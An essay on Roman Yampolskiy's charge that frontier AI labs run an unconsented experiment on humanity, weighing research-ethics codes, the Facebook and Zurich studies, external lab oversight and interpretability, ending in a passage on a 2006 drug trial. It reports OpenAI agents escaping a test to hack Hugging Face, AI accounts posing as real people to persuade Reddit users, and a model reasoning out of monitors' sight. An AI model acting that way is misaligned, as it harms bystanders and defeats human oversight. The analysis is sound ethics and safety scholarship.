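# Roman Yampolskiy's charge that AI labs are running an experiment on eight billion people without consent

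## What did Yampolskiy say, and where did the idea come from?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that people will never be able to keep control of an AI system much smarter than they are. In 2025, he said on two very popular interview podcasts that the companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are running an experiment on eight billion people. He borrowed the language of research ethics, saying that those people have not consented to the experiment and cannot.

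Yampolskiy uses the language of research ethics, the rules for studies on people. A human subject is a person whom a researcher studies, directly or through their data. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who has been told what they are agreeing to and understands it. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. These terms make the complaint stronger than a warning about danger, because engineers can make a dangerous experiment safer, but if nobody is able to consent to it, they would still lack consent after making it safer.

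### Yampolskiy's general view

Yampolskiy came to the subject from computer security. He said in Speak's *#2345*, a machine-made transcript of one of the two podcasts, that he finished his doctorate in 2008 and worked on keeping bots out of online casinos. The bots kept getting better at poker, and he began to ask what would happen when AI improved in the same way at everything else. He recalled in Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert*, a transcript of the other podcast, that for at least five years he believed he could help make AI safe. Then he came to think that every part of the problem was impossible to solve, and that looking closer only revealed more impossible parts.

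His 2024 book is titled *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He calls AI "unexplainable" because people cannot fully account for a system's decisions, and "unpredictable" because they cannot foresee its specific actions. His argument about consent is based on these two claims. His better-known argument about extinction is based on the claim that AI is "uncontrollable". He argues that a safety mechanism for superintelligence (in his use, a system smarter than all humans in all domains) would have to work at every level of ability the system ever reached, without one failure. He used an example to explain to the podcast host Joe Rogan why ordinary software standards are not enough. Suppose a system makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong. It would make a mistake every minute, and if a mistake can kill everyone, there is no second try. The example relies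 on a large assumption, that any of those mistakes could be the fatal one, but it does explain why he has so little patience with safety measures that mostly work. When Rogan put his estimate of the chance of doom at 99.9%, Yampolskiy answered that this was another way of saying nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely.

Yampolskiy uses and likes AI, and he wants companies to build narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures.

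### On The Joe Rogan Experience

Joe Rogan's interview with Yampolskiy, episode 2345, came out on 3 July 2025 (Gizmodo, *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*). A little over an hour in, Rogan recommended Yampolskiy's book to his listeners and asked whether writing it had felt futile, given that all this was going to happen anyway. Yampolskiy replied that optimism and pessimism were both biases and that he only wanted to report where the field stood. He said no one had a solution and there was not much time.

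Then, in a passage of about twenty seconds starting at about 1:09, he said he wanted a public conversation because "the large AI labs are running this experiment on 8,000,000,000 people". He said of the labs, "They don't have any consent. They cannot get consent." He explained that nobody can give it "because we don't understand what we're agreeing to". He would like people at least to know about the experiment, so that they could perhaps make some good decisions.

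Yampolskiy's charge contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the labs have not obtained consent so far, which a lab could in principle address by asking for it. The second is that they *cannot* obtain consent, which, if true, means that asking would not help.

It is also odd to tell people about an experiment so that they can decide, when they supposedly cannot understand it, but this is probably not a contradiction. Refusing takes less understanding than agreeing. A patient who learns that the doctor has no idea what a drug will do can refuse it for that reason. Yampolskiy's appeal to the public makes most sense as an invitation to refuse.

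### On The Diary of a CEO

Later in 2025 Yampolskiy gave the fuller version of the argument on *The Diary of a CEO*, the podcast of the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. He also made other remarks in the interview that have since become associated with the argument.

In the clips that introduce the episode, within the first minute or so, Yampolskiy says of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "he's gambling 8 billion lives on getting richer and more powerful". He had just complained that the AI companies broke every guardrail that safety researchers published a decade earlier. The accusation is about Altman's motives, and Yampolskiy was not talking about experiments or consent.

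Yampolskiy mentioned the experiment only in passing, about 47 minutes in. Bartlett had asked what anyone could do to turn things around. Yampolskiy replied that he believed in self-interest, and that the job was to persuade everyone with power over this technology that building it would be bad for *them*. He told these imagined builders to forget about the "eight billion people you're experimenting on with no permission, no consent", because "you will not be happy with the outcome". He seems to have doubted that the charge would move the people accused. A minute or so later he doubted that the law would stop them either, because there are loopholes and other jurisdictions, and no fine makes sense as a penalty for destroying humanity.

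The full argument comes about six minutes later. Yampolskiy had challenged the companies to publish a peer-reviewed paper explaining how they would control superintelligence. Bartlett found it strange that anyone would go ahead with even a 1% chance of human extinction. He said that if someone told him the liquid in his cup had a 1% chance of killing him, he would not drink it, even for a billion dollars if he survived.

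Yampolskiy thought the comparison too kind because in the real case everybody dies, not only the person drinking. (A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is, in expectation, 80 million deaths.) He then changed the question from whether the drinker would accept the odds to whether the rest of us would let him: "You don't get to make that choice for us." A researcher has valid consent, he said, only if the people in the study "comprehend what they are consenting to". If the systems are unexplainable and unpredictable, he argued, people can't know what they would be agreeing to, so by definition they can't consent, and "this experiment can never be run ethically". He concluded, "By definition, they are doing unethical experimentation on human subjects."

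The reply to Bartlett's drink and the point about comprehension are separate arguments, though they come within half a minute of each other and sound like one. The reply is about authority. It would be wrong for one person to gamble with everyone's life even if everyone understood the odds perfectly, as they do in Bartlett's example, where the odds are exactly 1%. The point about comprehension is about knowledge, and it would apply even to someone eager to take part. Showing that people can understand AI well enough to consent therefore doesn't answer the complaint about the drink, and showing that governments may accept risks on behalf of their citizens doesn't establish that any individual citizen understands those risks.

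Ten minutes later, Yampolskiy mentioned ethics boards by name while criticizing the morals of whoever is running the computer simulation he thinks it close to certain we live in. He pointed out that a scientist who wants to run an experiment at a university has to submit a proposal to a panel of ethicists, and said the panel would forbid the sort of cruelty the world contains. He did not mention the AI labs at this point, but he had just held them to the same standard.

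### Checking the words, and how they changed

All of these quotations come from machine transcripts, so the exact words could be slightly off, but the substance is very unlikely to be wrong. Sozai's transcript puts the same speaker label on every line, so the reader has to infer who is talking, which is not hard in the passage on consent. Another machine transcript of the same episode has a stray word in a key sentence ("get consent experiment by definition", where Sozai has "get consent by definition"), but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Speak's transcript of the Rogan interview is rougher. It has "PDO levels" where Yampolskiy must have said "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the sentences on consent are clean and agree with what he told Bartlett.

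Retellings have distorted the charge more than transcription errors have. The short version, that the labs are gambling with the lives of eight billion people in an experiment nobody can consent to, combines the line about Altman with the argument about human subjects. Shortform's *#2345*, a published summary of the Rogan episode, twice credits the point about consent to Rogan. In the transcript, Yampolskiy makes the point, and Rogan agrees and adds that the people running the experiment are odd.

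The same Shortform summary also softens the claim. It says the experiments go ahead "without proper consent", which suggests that the labs could get proper consent but have neglected to. One of its counterarguments is that regulation and transparent communication could secure consent. That is a fair answer to "they don't have any consent", but it doesn't answer "they cannot get consent" unless someone also explains how a regulator could communicate what the builders themselves do not know.

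### The older argument: danger and review boards

Yampolskiy had been comparing AI research with experiments on people for more than a decade by then, but he had earlier drawn a different conclusion from the comparison. *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (Yampolskiy, 2013), a blog post published on 27 May, started from research that the law already bans or restricts, such as human cloning, some medical and psychological experiments on humans, and work on great apes. Society considers such research unethical, he wrote, because of its "potential detrimental impact on the test subjects". He also cited moratoriums on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He argued that software that sorts mail or checks spelling was fine, but that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems in any domain, belonged with the dangerous technologies.

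Yampolskiy's first reason was that AGI could improve itself, outcompete people at everything and leave them vulnerable to extinction. He illustrated the danger with a machine that is told to make all people happy and does so by lobotomizing them or surgically fixing a smile on every face. His second reason was that an AGI might be conscious, in which case experiments on it could make it suffer.

Neither of these mentions consent. On a close reading, the post treats the machine as the only test subject and puts humanity in the position of a city near a weapons laboratory. In the 2025 charge, eight billion people become test subjects.

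In 2013, Yampolskiy proposed AI research review boards modeled on the boards that review medical research. A team of AI experts would review each proposal and decide whether it concerned a system for a limited domain or might lead to full AGI. Proposals that might lead to uncontrolled AGI would lose their funding or face a partial or complete ban, with a possible exception for work on safety and control. The boards would have considered only what the researchers were building, and not, as medical boards do, what the subjects know and whether they have agreed.

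The idea is probably somewhat older than the post. Yampolskiy and Fox set out the same comparison and the same boards at greater length in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article that expands a 2011 conference paper. They cite institutional review boards as a precedent, because these have overseen university research since the 1970s and have managed to regulate it despite limited formal powers. They also cite the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which wrote safety rules in the 1970s that biologists have largely kept, although breaking them could have given a scientist a competitive edge. Unlike the blog post, the article attaches a condition to its verdict on AGI research. It calls such research unethical "without careful safety design in advance", so research with that design could presumably go ahead. Yampolskiy and Fox also challenge the scientific community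 to build systems that provably keep human-friendly values while improving themselves.

Yampolskiy's early objection was about danger, which is a matter of degree, so someone who solved the safety problem would have answered it. Once he had decided that nobody could solve it, his language gradually hardened. In the University of Louisville's *Q&A* about his 2024 book, he still wanted developers to slow or suspend work on superintelligence until they could assure its safety. By September 2026, in an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he was saying, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

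The reason he gave there was control, since no complex software can run forever without a single mistake. The consent argument leads to the same conclusion for a different reason, because waiting does not help if people can never understand what they would be consenting to. But danger has remained his main theme. When he spoke to Lex Fridman in 2024, he began by sorting the bad outcomes into those where everyone is dead and those where everyone wishes they were (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*).

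### The argument in premises

Taken out of conversation, the 2025 argument about consent looks like this:

1. A person can consent to an experiment only if they comprehend what they are consenting to.
2. Nobody can comprehend these AI systems, because they are unexplainable and unpredictable.
3. It is unethical to experiment on people without their consent.
4. By building these systems, the AI labs are running an experiment on everyone alive.

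Together, (1) and (2) imply that nobody can consent to an experiment with such systems. With (3) and (4), they imply that what the labs are doing is unethical. Yampolskiy goes from "unethical" to "never" because consent is impossible, not merely unrequested, so no redesign of the experiment would help if it used the same kind of system.

Yampolskiy's argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. His phrase "by definition" makes this look harder than it is. It may be true by definition that informed consent requires comprehension, but not that frontier AI is incomprehensible or that building and selling it counts as an experiment on human subjects. He made the claim about the experiment on both podcasts without arguing for it.

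Yampolskiy's argument also requires "these systems" to mean the same thing throughout, but in the interviews the meaning shifts. His best argument for unpredictability concerns superintelligence. He told Bartlett that if he could predict every move of a superintelligent chess player, he would be playing at its level, and it would not be smarter than he is. That is close to a proof, but it applies to a machine that, as he said in the same conversation, did not yet exist. Yet he says the labs are running the experiment now. If he means today's models, he needs evidence that people cannot understand them well enough to consent. If he means superintelligent systems, the labs are still preparing the experiment.

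On the most charitable reading, the experiment is the whole course of AI development, from the models now on sale to whatever comes at the end. It would then already be under way, with everyone in it and nobody able to comprehend where it leads. Yampolskiy never spelled this out, but it fits what he said to both hosts, and it means he doesn't have to show that nobody can understand a chatbot.

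## Is building frontier AI an experiment on human subjects?

In ordinary speech, almost any venture with an uncertain outcome is an experiment, but the word has a narrower meaning in research ethics. Yampolskiy's fourth premise, that building these systems is an experiment on everyone alive, depends on the narrower meaning, because the duty to obtain consent comes from research ethics.

### The codes and the American rule

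American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in 1947, as part of their judgment on doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first point makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Another forbids any experiment that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except perhaps where the experimenting physicians are subjects too. (AI developers would qualify for the exception, since they are among the eight billion.)

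The Belmont Report followed in the United States in 1979, after the public learned that government doctors had spent four decades watching Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, go untreated. It requires researchers to respect persons, which includes getting their informed consent, to weigh risks against benefits, and to choose subjects fairly. The commission that wrote it also distinguished research from practice. A doctor who tries something new on a patient isn't doing research merely because the procedure is untested, though the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early. By that standard, releasing a chatbot isn't research merely because the chatbot is new, but there is a case for formally studying one that is radically new.

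The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, covers medical research. It requires researchers to write a protocol, have an independent ethics committee approve it before they start, obtain consent, and change or stop the study if the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits.

In the United States, the main legal text is the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human subjects. It defines research as "a systematic investigation", including testing and evaluation, that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The University of South Alabama's *Common Rule Revisions* gives the definition of a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. The revised rule does not define generalizable knowledge,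 as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College notes in its guidance, so institutions have to supply their own definitions.

Under the Common Rule, federal funds can't pay for research on human subjects unless the institution sends its proposals to an ethics board and obtains informed consent, according to the legal guide Health Information & the Law. The rule generally doesn't cover a company that spends its own money on its own product. Private drug companies still need consent to test experimental drugs on people, because the Food and Drug Administration has a separate definition of human-subjects research. That definition, which Marshall University lists alongside the Common Rule's, covers any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a new drug or medical device, and at least one human subject.

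### Training, release and superintelligence

When a company trains a model inside its lab, the people who might count as human subjects are those who wrote the training text and the contractors who rate the model's answers. The company does nothing to the writers, and much of what it takes from them was already public. It does interact with the raters, but mainly to learn about the model. It is less obvious whether the company seeks generalizable knowledge. Companies keep much of what they learn secret, but secret knowledge can still generalize. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed evidence from an outside assessment of its research because the information "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could do that only if it were useful outside Anthropic. So a lab can be doing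 research in the rule's sense and still have no human subjects.

It can also hurt people who are not subjects. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was not studying Hugging Face's staff and users, so they were bystanders. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on science, asked the government about the incident in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Such cases may become more serious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists internal use, often long before release, among the settings where the most severe risks of losing control may arise.

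Releasing a model fits the definition best. The users are living individuals, and the company interacts with them through the product and can record and study what they type. If it gives different versions to randomly chosen groups, it is also intervening. The purpose may not fit, because improving a product is not usually thought of as seeking generalizable knowledge, though research for a paper on how chatbots affect people plainly meets that requirement. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, reports a four-week randomized trial with 981 participants who had agreed to take part. Hundreds of millions of other people were using ChatGPT at the time without joining any study.

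A future superintelligence fits the Common Rule's definition of human subjects research worst. Everyone alive would be exposed to it, and the system's actions would be the intervention. But its builders would not be collecting information about eight billion people, and in the outcome Yampolskiy expects, nobody would be left to learn anything. Under the rule's wording, the people harmed would not be human subjects.

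Under American law, then, the premise is mostly false. The moral question is different, because the source of funding doesn't affect why it is wrong to experiment on people without asking. One reason is that the researcher uses people as a means of finding something out, and another is that the researcher exposes them to a chance of harm they did not choose, which philosophers call risk imposition. Only the first reason requires an experiment, since building a superintelligence would impose the same risk even if nobody studied the results.

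### Why call it an experiment?

AI companies describe their own work in terms that sound a lot like experimentation. Yampolskiy told Bartlett that the makers of these systems have to experiment on their own product to find out what it can do. They train it on a vast amount of text and then test whether it speaks French, does mathematics or lies, whereas a bridge engineer knows what a bridge is supposed to carry before anyone drives over it.

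OpenAI has extended the same reasoning to the public. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it wrote that laboratory testing cannot reveal every way people will use or abuse its technology, and that "learning from real-world use" is critical to making safer systems over time. Releasing systems in stages to learn from the public in this way is called iterative deployment. OpenAI's argument for it is good, because keeping a system secret until it is very powerful and then releasing it all at once would probably be worse. But the argument depends on the company learning something from public use that it couldn't find out by itself, and researchers use human subjects for the same reason.

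Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, makes the charge directly in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She traces the problem to the software industry's habit of keeping products in permanent "beta" so that companies can watch a whole population use them in real time. She calls generative AI an extreme case, and her examples are students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs with invented citations. Her charge doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it avoids the gap between today's models and future ones that weakens Yampolskiy's version.

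The idea predates frontier AI. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, that engineering is social experimentation, because engineers work in partial ignorance, can't be sure of the outcome, and learn how a design behaves by watching it in use. They acknowledged differences from a laboratory experiment, including the lack of control groups, but still thought engineers owed the public the care that a responsible experimenter owes a subject, including information and, where possible, a safe exit. One of their examples of what goes wrong was the Titanic, which had too few lifeboats.

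The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel turned this idea into a checklist. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and risks. His research programme, as the Dutch university federation 4TU describes it, starts from the view that nobody can remove all the uncertainty before a technology enters society, so a single decision to allow or forbid it makes little sense. He derived sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment from the principles of medical ethics. Among other things, the experimenters should:

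- have no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge;
- contain the risks, scale up gradually, and be able and willing to stop;
- inform the subjects, give them influence over the experiment and let them withdraw;
- get approval from a democratically legitimate body;
- make any harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it.

Frontier AI companies can claim to meet some of these conditions in part, since they release models in stages and monitor how people use them, but they do badly on others. The Hugging Face incident was a failure of containment, and a person can't withdraw by giving up chatbots, because other people's use of them still changes the world that person lives in. A superintelligence that nobody could control would completely fail the conditions on stopping and reversing harm.

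But van de Poel replaces individual consent with information, a say in the experiment, the ability to withdraw and democratic approval, because getting consent from every member of a society is impractical. His framework therefore supports Yampolskiy's claim that AI development is an experiment but undermines his claim that no experiment is ethical without the subjects' consent.

### Does the label prove too much?

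If partial ignorance is enough to make something an experiment, then the first smartphones were an experiment on the public, and so are most new products. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* accepts this, saying that being experimental is a matter of degree and that even a new bridge is experimental to some extent. Yet hardly anyone thinks a bridge builder needs the consent of every driver, let alone of everyone who lives downstream.

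The Common Rule's definition of research doesn't mention a protocol, a hypothesis or a control group, so the lack of all three in AI development is a weaker objection to Yampolskiy's charge than it looks. Even the rule's definition of a clinical trial, in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), says only that the interventions "may include placebo or other control". An experiment with no protocol is a badly run experiment, and its lack of a protocol is unlikely to reassure an ethics board. However, the lack of a design suggests that research isn't the main purpose of AI development. Companies release models mainly to sell them, and what they learn is partly a by-product.

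The bridge example is the harder problem for Yampolskiy. His argument needs a single meaning of "experiment" under which AI development is an experiment and experiments require everyone's consent. AI development clearly counts in the broad sense, but so does the bridge, and there is no general duty to get everyone's consent for experiments of that kind. That duty is well established for experiments in the narrow sense, which mostly doesn't cover AI development.

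Yampolskiy could narrow the premise about consent to cover only social experiments that could do grave and irreversible harm to people who have no way out. That would exempt most bridges and phones but still cover an uncontrollable superintelligence. This is probably the best version of his argument, but it relies on the size of the risk and the lack of an exit, so it would be nearly as strong without the word "experiment".

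### Facebook and Zurich

Two well-known studies did have human subjects in the strict sense, and those subjects did not know it.

Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For some users, Facebook withheld a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, a share of those with negative words. Control groups lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, about one fewer per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative ones.

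The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, decided that its ethics board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After an outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about the lack of consent and of any chance to opt out, but noted that a private company was not obliged to follow the Common Rule. The study therefore fell outside the rule even though it had a hypothesis, a control group, hundreds of thousands of subjects and a published paper.

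The University of Zurich's study did go to an ethics committee. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and posed as real people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so the reply could appeal to them personally. The draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

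The forum's moderators and members learned about this only afterwards. The committee had warned the researchers that the project was exceptionally challenging and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. OpenAI had already used material from the same forum to test persuasion. It had models write replies to old posts and asked evaluators to compare them with human replies, so nobody on the forum had to be deceived.

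Consent was possible in both studies, though asking for it might have distorted the results. The studies also show that a review can achieve little when the reviewers lack jurisdiction or can only advise.

### The nearest thing to an ethics board

In 2013, Yampolskiy proposed boards that could cut off funding for dangerous AI research or have it banned. The oversight in place in late 2026 is closer to inspection.

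The deepest access is at Anthropic. Six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, work in its offices with company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. METR can publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and decides for itself what falls within them. This is an improvement on the terms for a review of the company's August risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed altogether, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. (It made no redactions to that one.)

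The right to redact matters in practice. In its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Six outside evaluators had seen that evidence, but when a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version of the report, Anthropic refused. In the letter of refusal, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, dated 4 December, White (2026) conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

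OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Transluce's team has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that is not public, and can read the models' raw reasoning. It can't publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-like access, which Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research has six people there for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought Goodfire's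 part looked more like contract work for OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

An ethics board can refuse to let a study begin, but the terms that these companies and assessors have described don't give an assessor the power to halt a training run. They provide for access and publication, and Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but the decision to halt training stays with the company. Anthropic voluntarily postponed the training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic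 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might delay it further. Nearly three months before Amodei announced the delay, news came out that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing (Ruberry 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

An Illinois law that the governor signed in July 2026 requires independent third parties to audit large frontier developers' safety practices every year. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) explained the requirement while the bill awaited signature. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit of safety practices differs from review by a board that approves each study in advance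 and checks what its subjects have been told. A developer could have excellent safety practices even if nobody outside the company had agreed to the risk.

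## Is consent impossible, as he argues?

In two 2019 papers, six years before the podcasts, Yampolskiy explained why he calls AI unexplainable and unpredictable. He was more careful there than in the interviews, and he conceded several points that matter for consent.

### Two impossibility arguments

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy calls an AI system unexplainable if it makes some decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. The bank could give an applicant all hundred facts and every weight in the network, which would be accurate but incomprehensible. Or it could name the two facts that mattered most. The applicant would understand that explanation, but it would omit the other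 98 facts, without which the decision might have been different.

He generalizes this with a result about data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explanation as a kind of lossless compression. No method can shorten every string of N bits, because there are 2^N of them and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings. He concludes that some decisions have no short and accurate explanation.

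The counting argument is sound, but it shows only that some strings resist compression, and real decisions are not random strings. The demand for 100% accuracy is also much stricter than anything people ask of a bank or a doctor. Someone refused a mortgage mostly wants to know what would have changed the answer. An explanation like "With a slightly higher income you would have got it" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network.

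Yampolskiy also claims that some explanations would be beyond any human, which is more plausible for superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he ties an algorithm's complexity to the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. If some ideas take an IQ above 250 to follow, nobody alive could follow them.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is the argument he later gave Bartlett about chess, that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's every move would be as smart as it is. His example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its developers didn't know which move it would choose on any given turn, but they knew it would try to win.

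However, a person deciding whether to consent mostly cares about the outcome. Anyone who bets their savings on beating Deep Blue at chess can understand that they will lose the money without foreseeing a single move. Yampolskiy grants that people can typically predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the steps in between, and that they can still make statistical predictions that are better than random. In 2019 he drew a modest conclusion from this, that AI could never be 100% safe but people could still aim for safer AI.

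He makes a better argument in the same paper, though only in a sentence or two. Everyone knew Deep Blue's goal, but he points out that in most real-world cases even the system's overall goal may be unclear. Knowing that a superintelligence will achieve its goal doesn't help much if nobody knows what that goal will be.

Yampolskiy's argument that consent is impossible is hard to reconcile with his near-certainty of doom. A person who learns that a machine will almost certainly kill everyone has understood the most important thing about it. They would presumably refuse, but having good reason to refuse does not make them unable to consent.

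### Can anyone explain or predict today's models?

Nobody can fully explain frontier models, and the people who build them admit it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He compares making a model to growing a plant.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have partly given up on a complete explanation. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that a complete account had proven difficult and that the team had moved toward work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text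 is going better, though the team doesn't yet trust the tools as a main safeguard. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks researchers misread early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. In one older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but after ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of them did. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to falls short of knowing what the whole model will do.

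Developers have had an easier way to check on models, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this method is getting worse. Lindsey noted that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. So Yampolskiy is right that nobody can give a complete explanation, but partial explanations exist, and patients have never needed a complete one to give consent.

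The record on prediction is also mixed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In late 2024, researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the caliber of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Someone who agreed to AI development in early 2025 because experts expected it to be gradual would have got something quite different from what they agreed to.

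But these were errors about speed, and most went in the same direction. Todd reckons that anyone who took what company leaders expected within six months, and allowed six to 18 months for it, would have done pretty well. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. A few people expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace in their very aggressive scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. These errors are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but they are far from proof that nobody can forecast AI at all.

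### How much does a patient have to understand?

Patients don't have to understand how a treatment works to consent to it. Doctors gave general anesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and the explanation is still incomplete. A patient needs to know what the doctor proposes to do, what the known risks are, and that there may be others nobody has discovered.

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill defend a view like this in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They argue that consent can never be fully specific, because every description of a procedure leaves something out. They think of consent as a waiver. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the ordinary duty not to cut people open, but only for this surgeon and this purpose. She has to know which duties she is waiving, but she doesn't need a full account of what might happen. Gopal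 Sreenivasan went further in *The Lancet* in 2003, arguing that researchers must disclose the relevant information and try to help volunteers understand it, but that a volunteer's consent can be valid even if she doesn't understand all of it.

A stricter standard would invalidate a lot of ordinary research. *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial* cites surveys in which a fifth of patients, at the end of a trial, didn't know the name of the medicine they had been testing, and 30–40% didn't know they could have withdrawn at any time. The second gap is much more serious, because a person can make a sensible decision about a drug without remembering its name, but someone who thinks they can't leave has misunderstood what they agreed to.

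### The London drug trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received infusions of TGN1412, an antibody that nobody had ever given to a human, and two others received a placebo. The company TeGenero was developing the antibody to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. It worked by strongly activating T cells, which are part of the immune system.

The men had signed a 13-page consent form. According to *Improved participants’ understanding in a healthy volunteer study*, later investigations found that the form left out many essential elements and was full of complex language, and that the volunteers had no real understanding of the risks.

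All six received the drug at about the same time. They began to react within minutes, as their T cells released large amounts of signaling proteins, and within 12 to 16 hours of the dose they were all in intensive care (*Cancer immunotherapy trials* gives the timings). They all survived, but some had permanent injuries, as *Living in LALA land?* records.

Scientists then spent years working out why. Regulators ruled out contamination. Another theory, that the drug's target differed slightly between monkeys and humans, failed when the two turned out to be identical. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* dates the first probable explanation to 2010, when researchers proposed that the drug had also set off a type of memory T cell that behaves differently in people.

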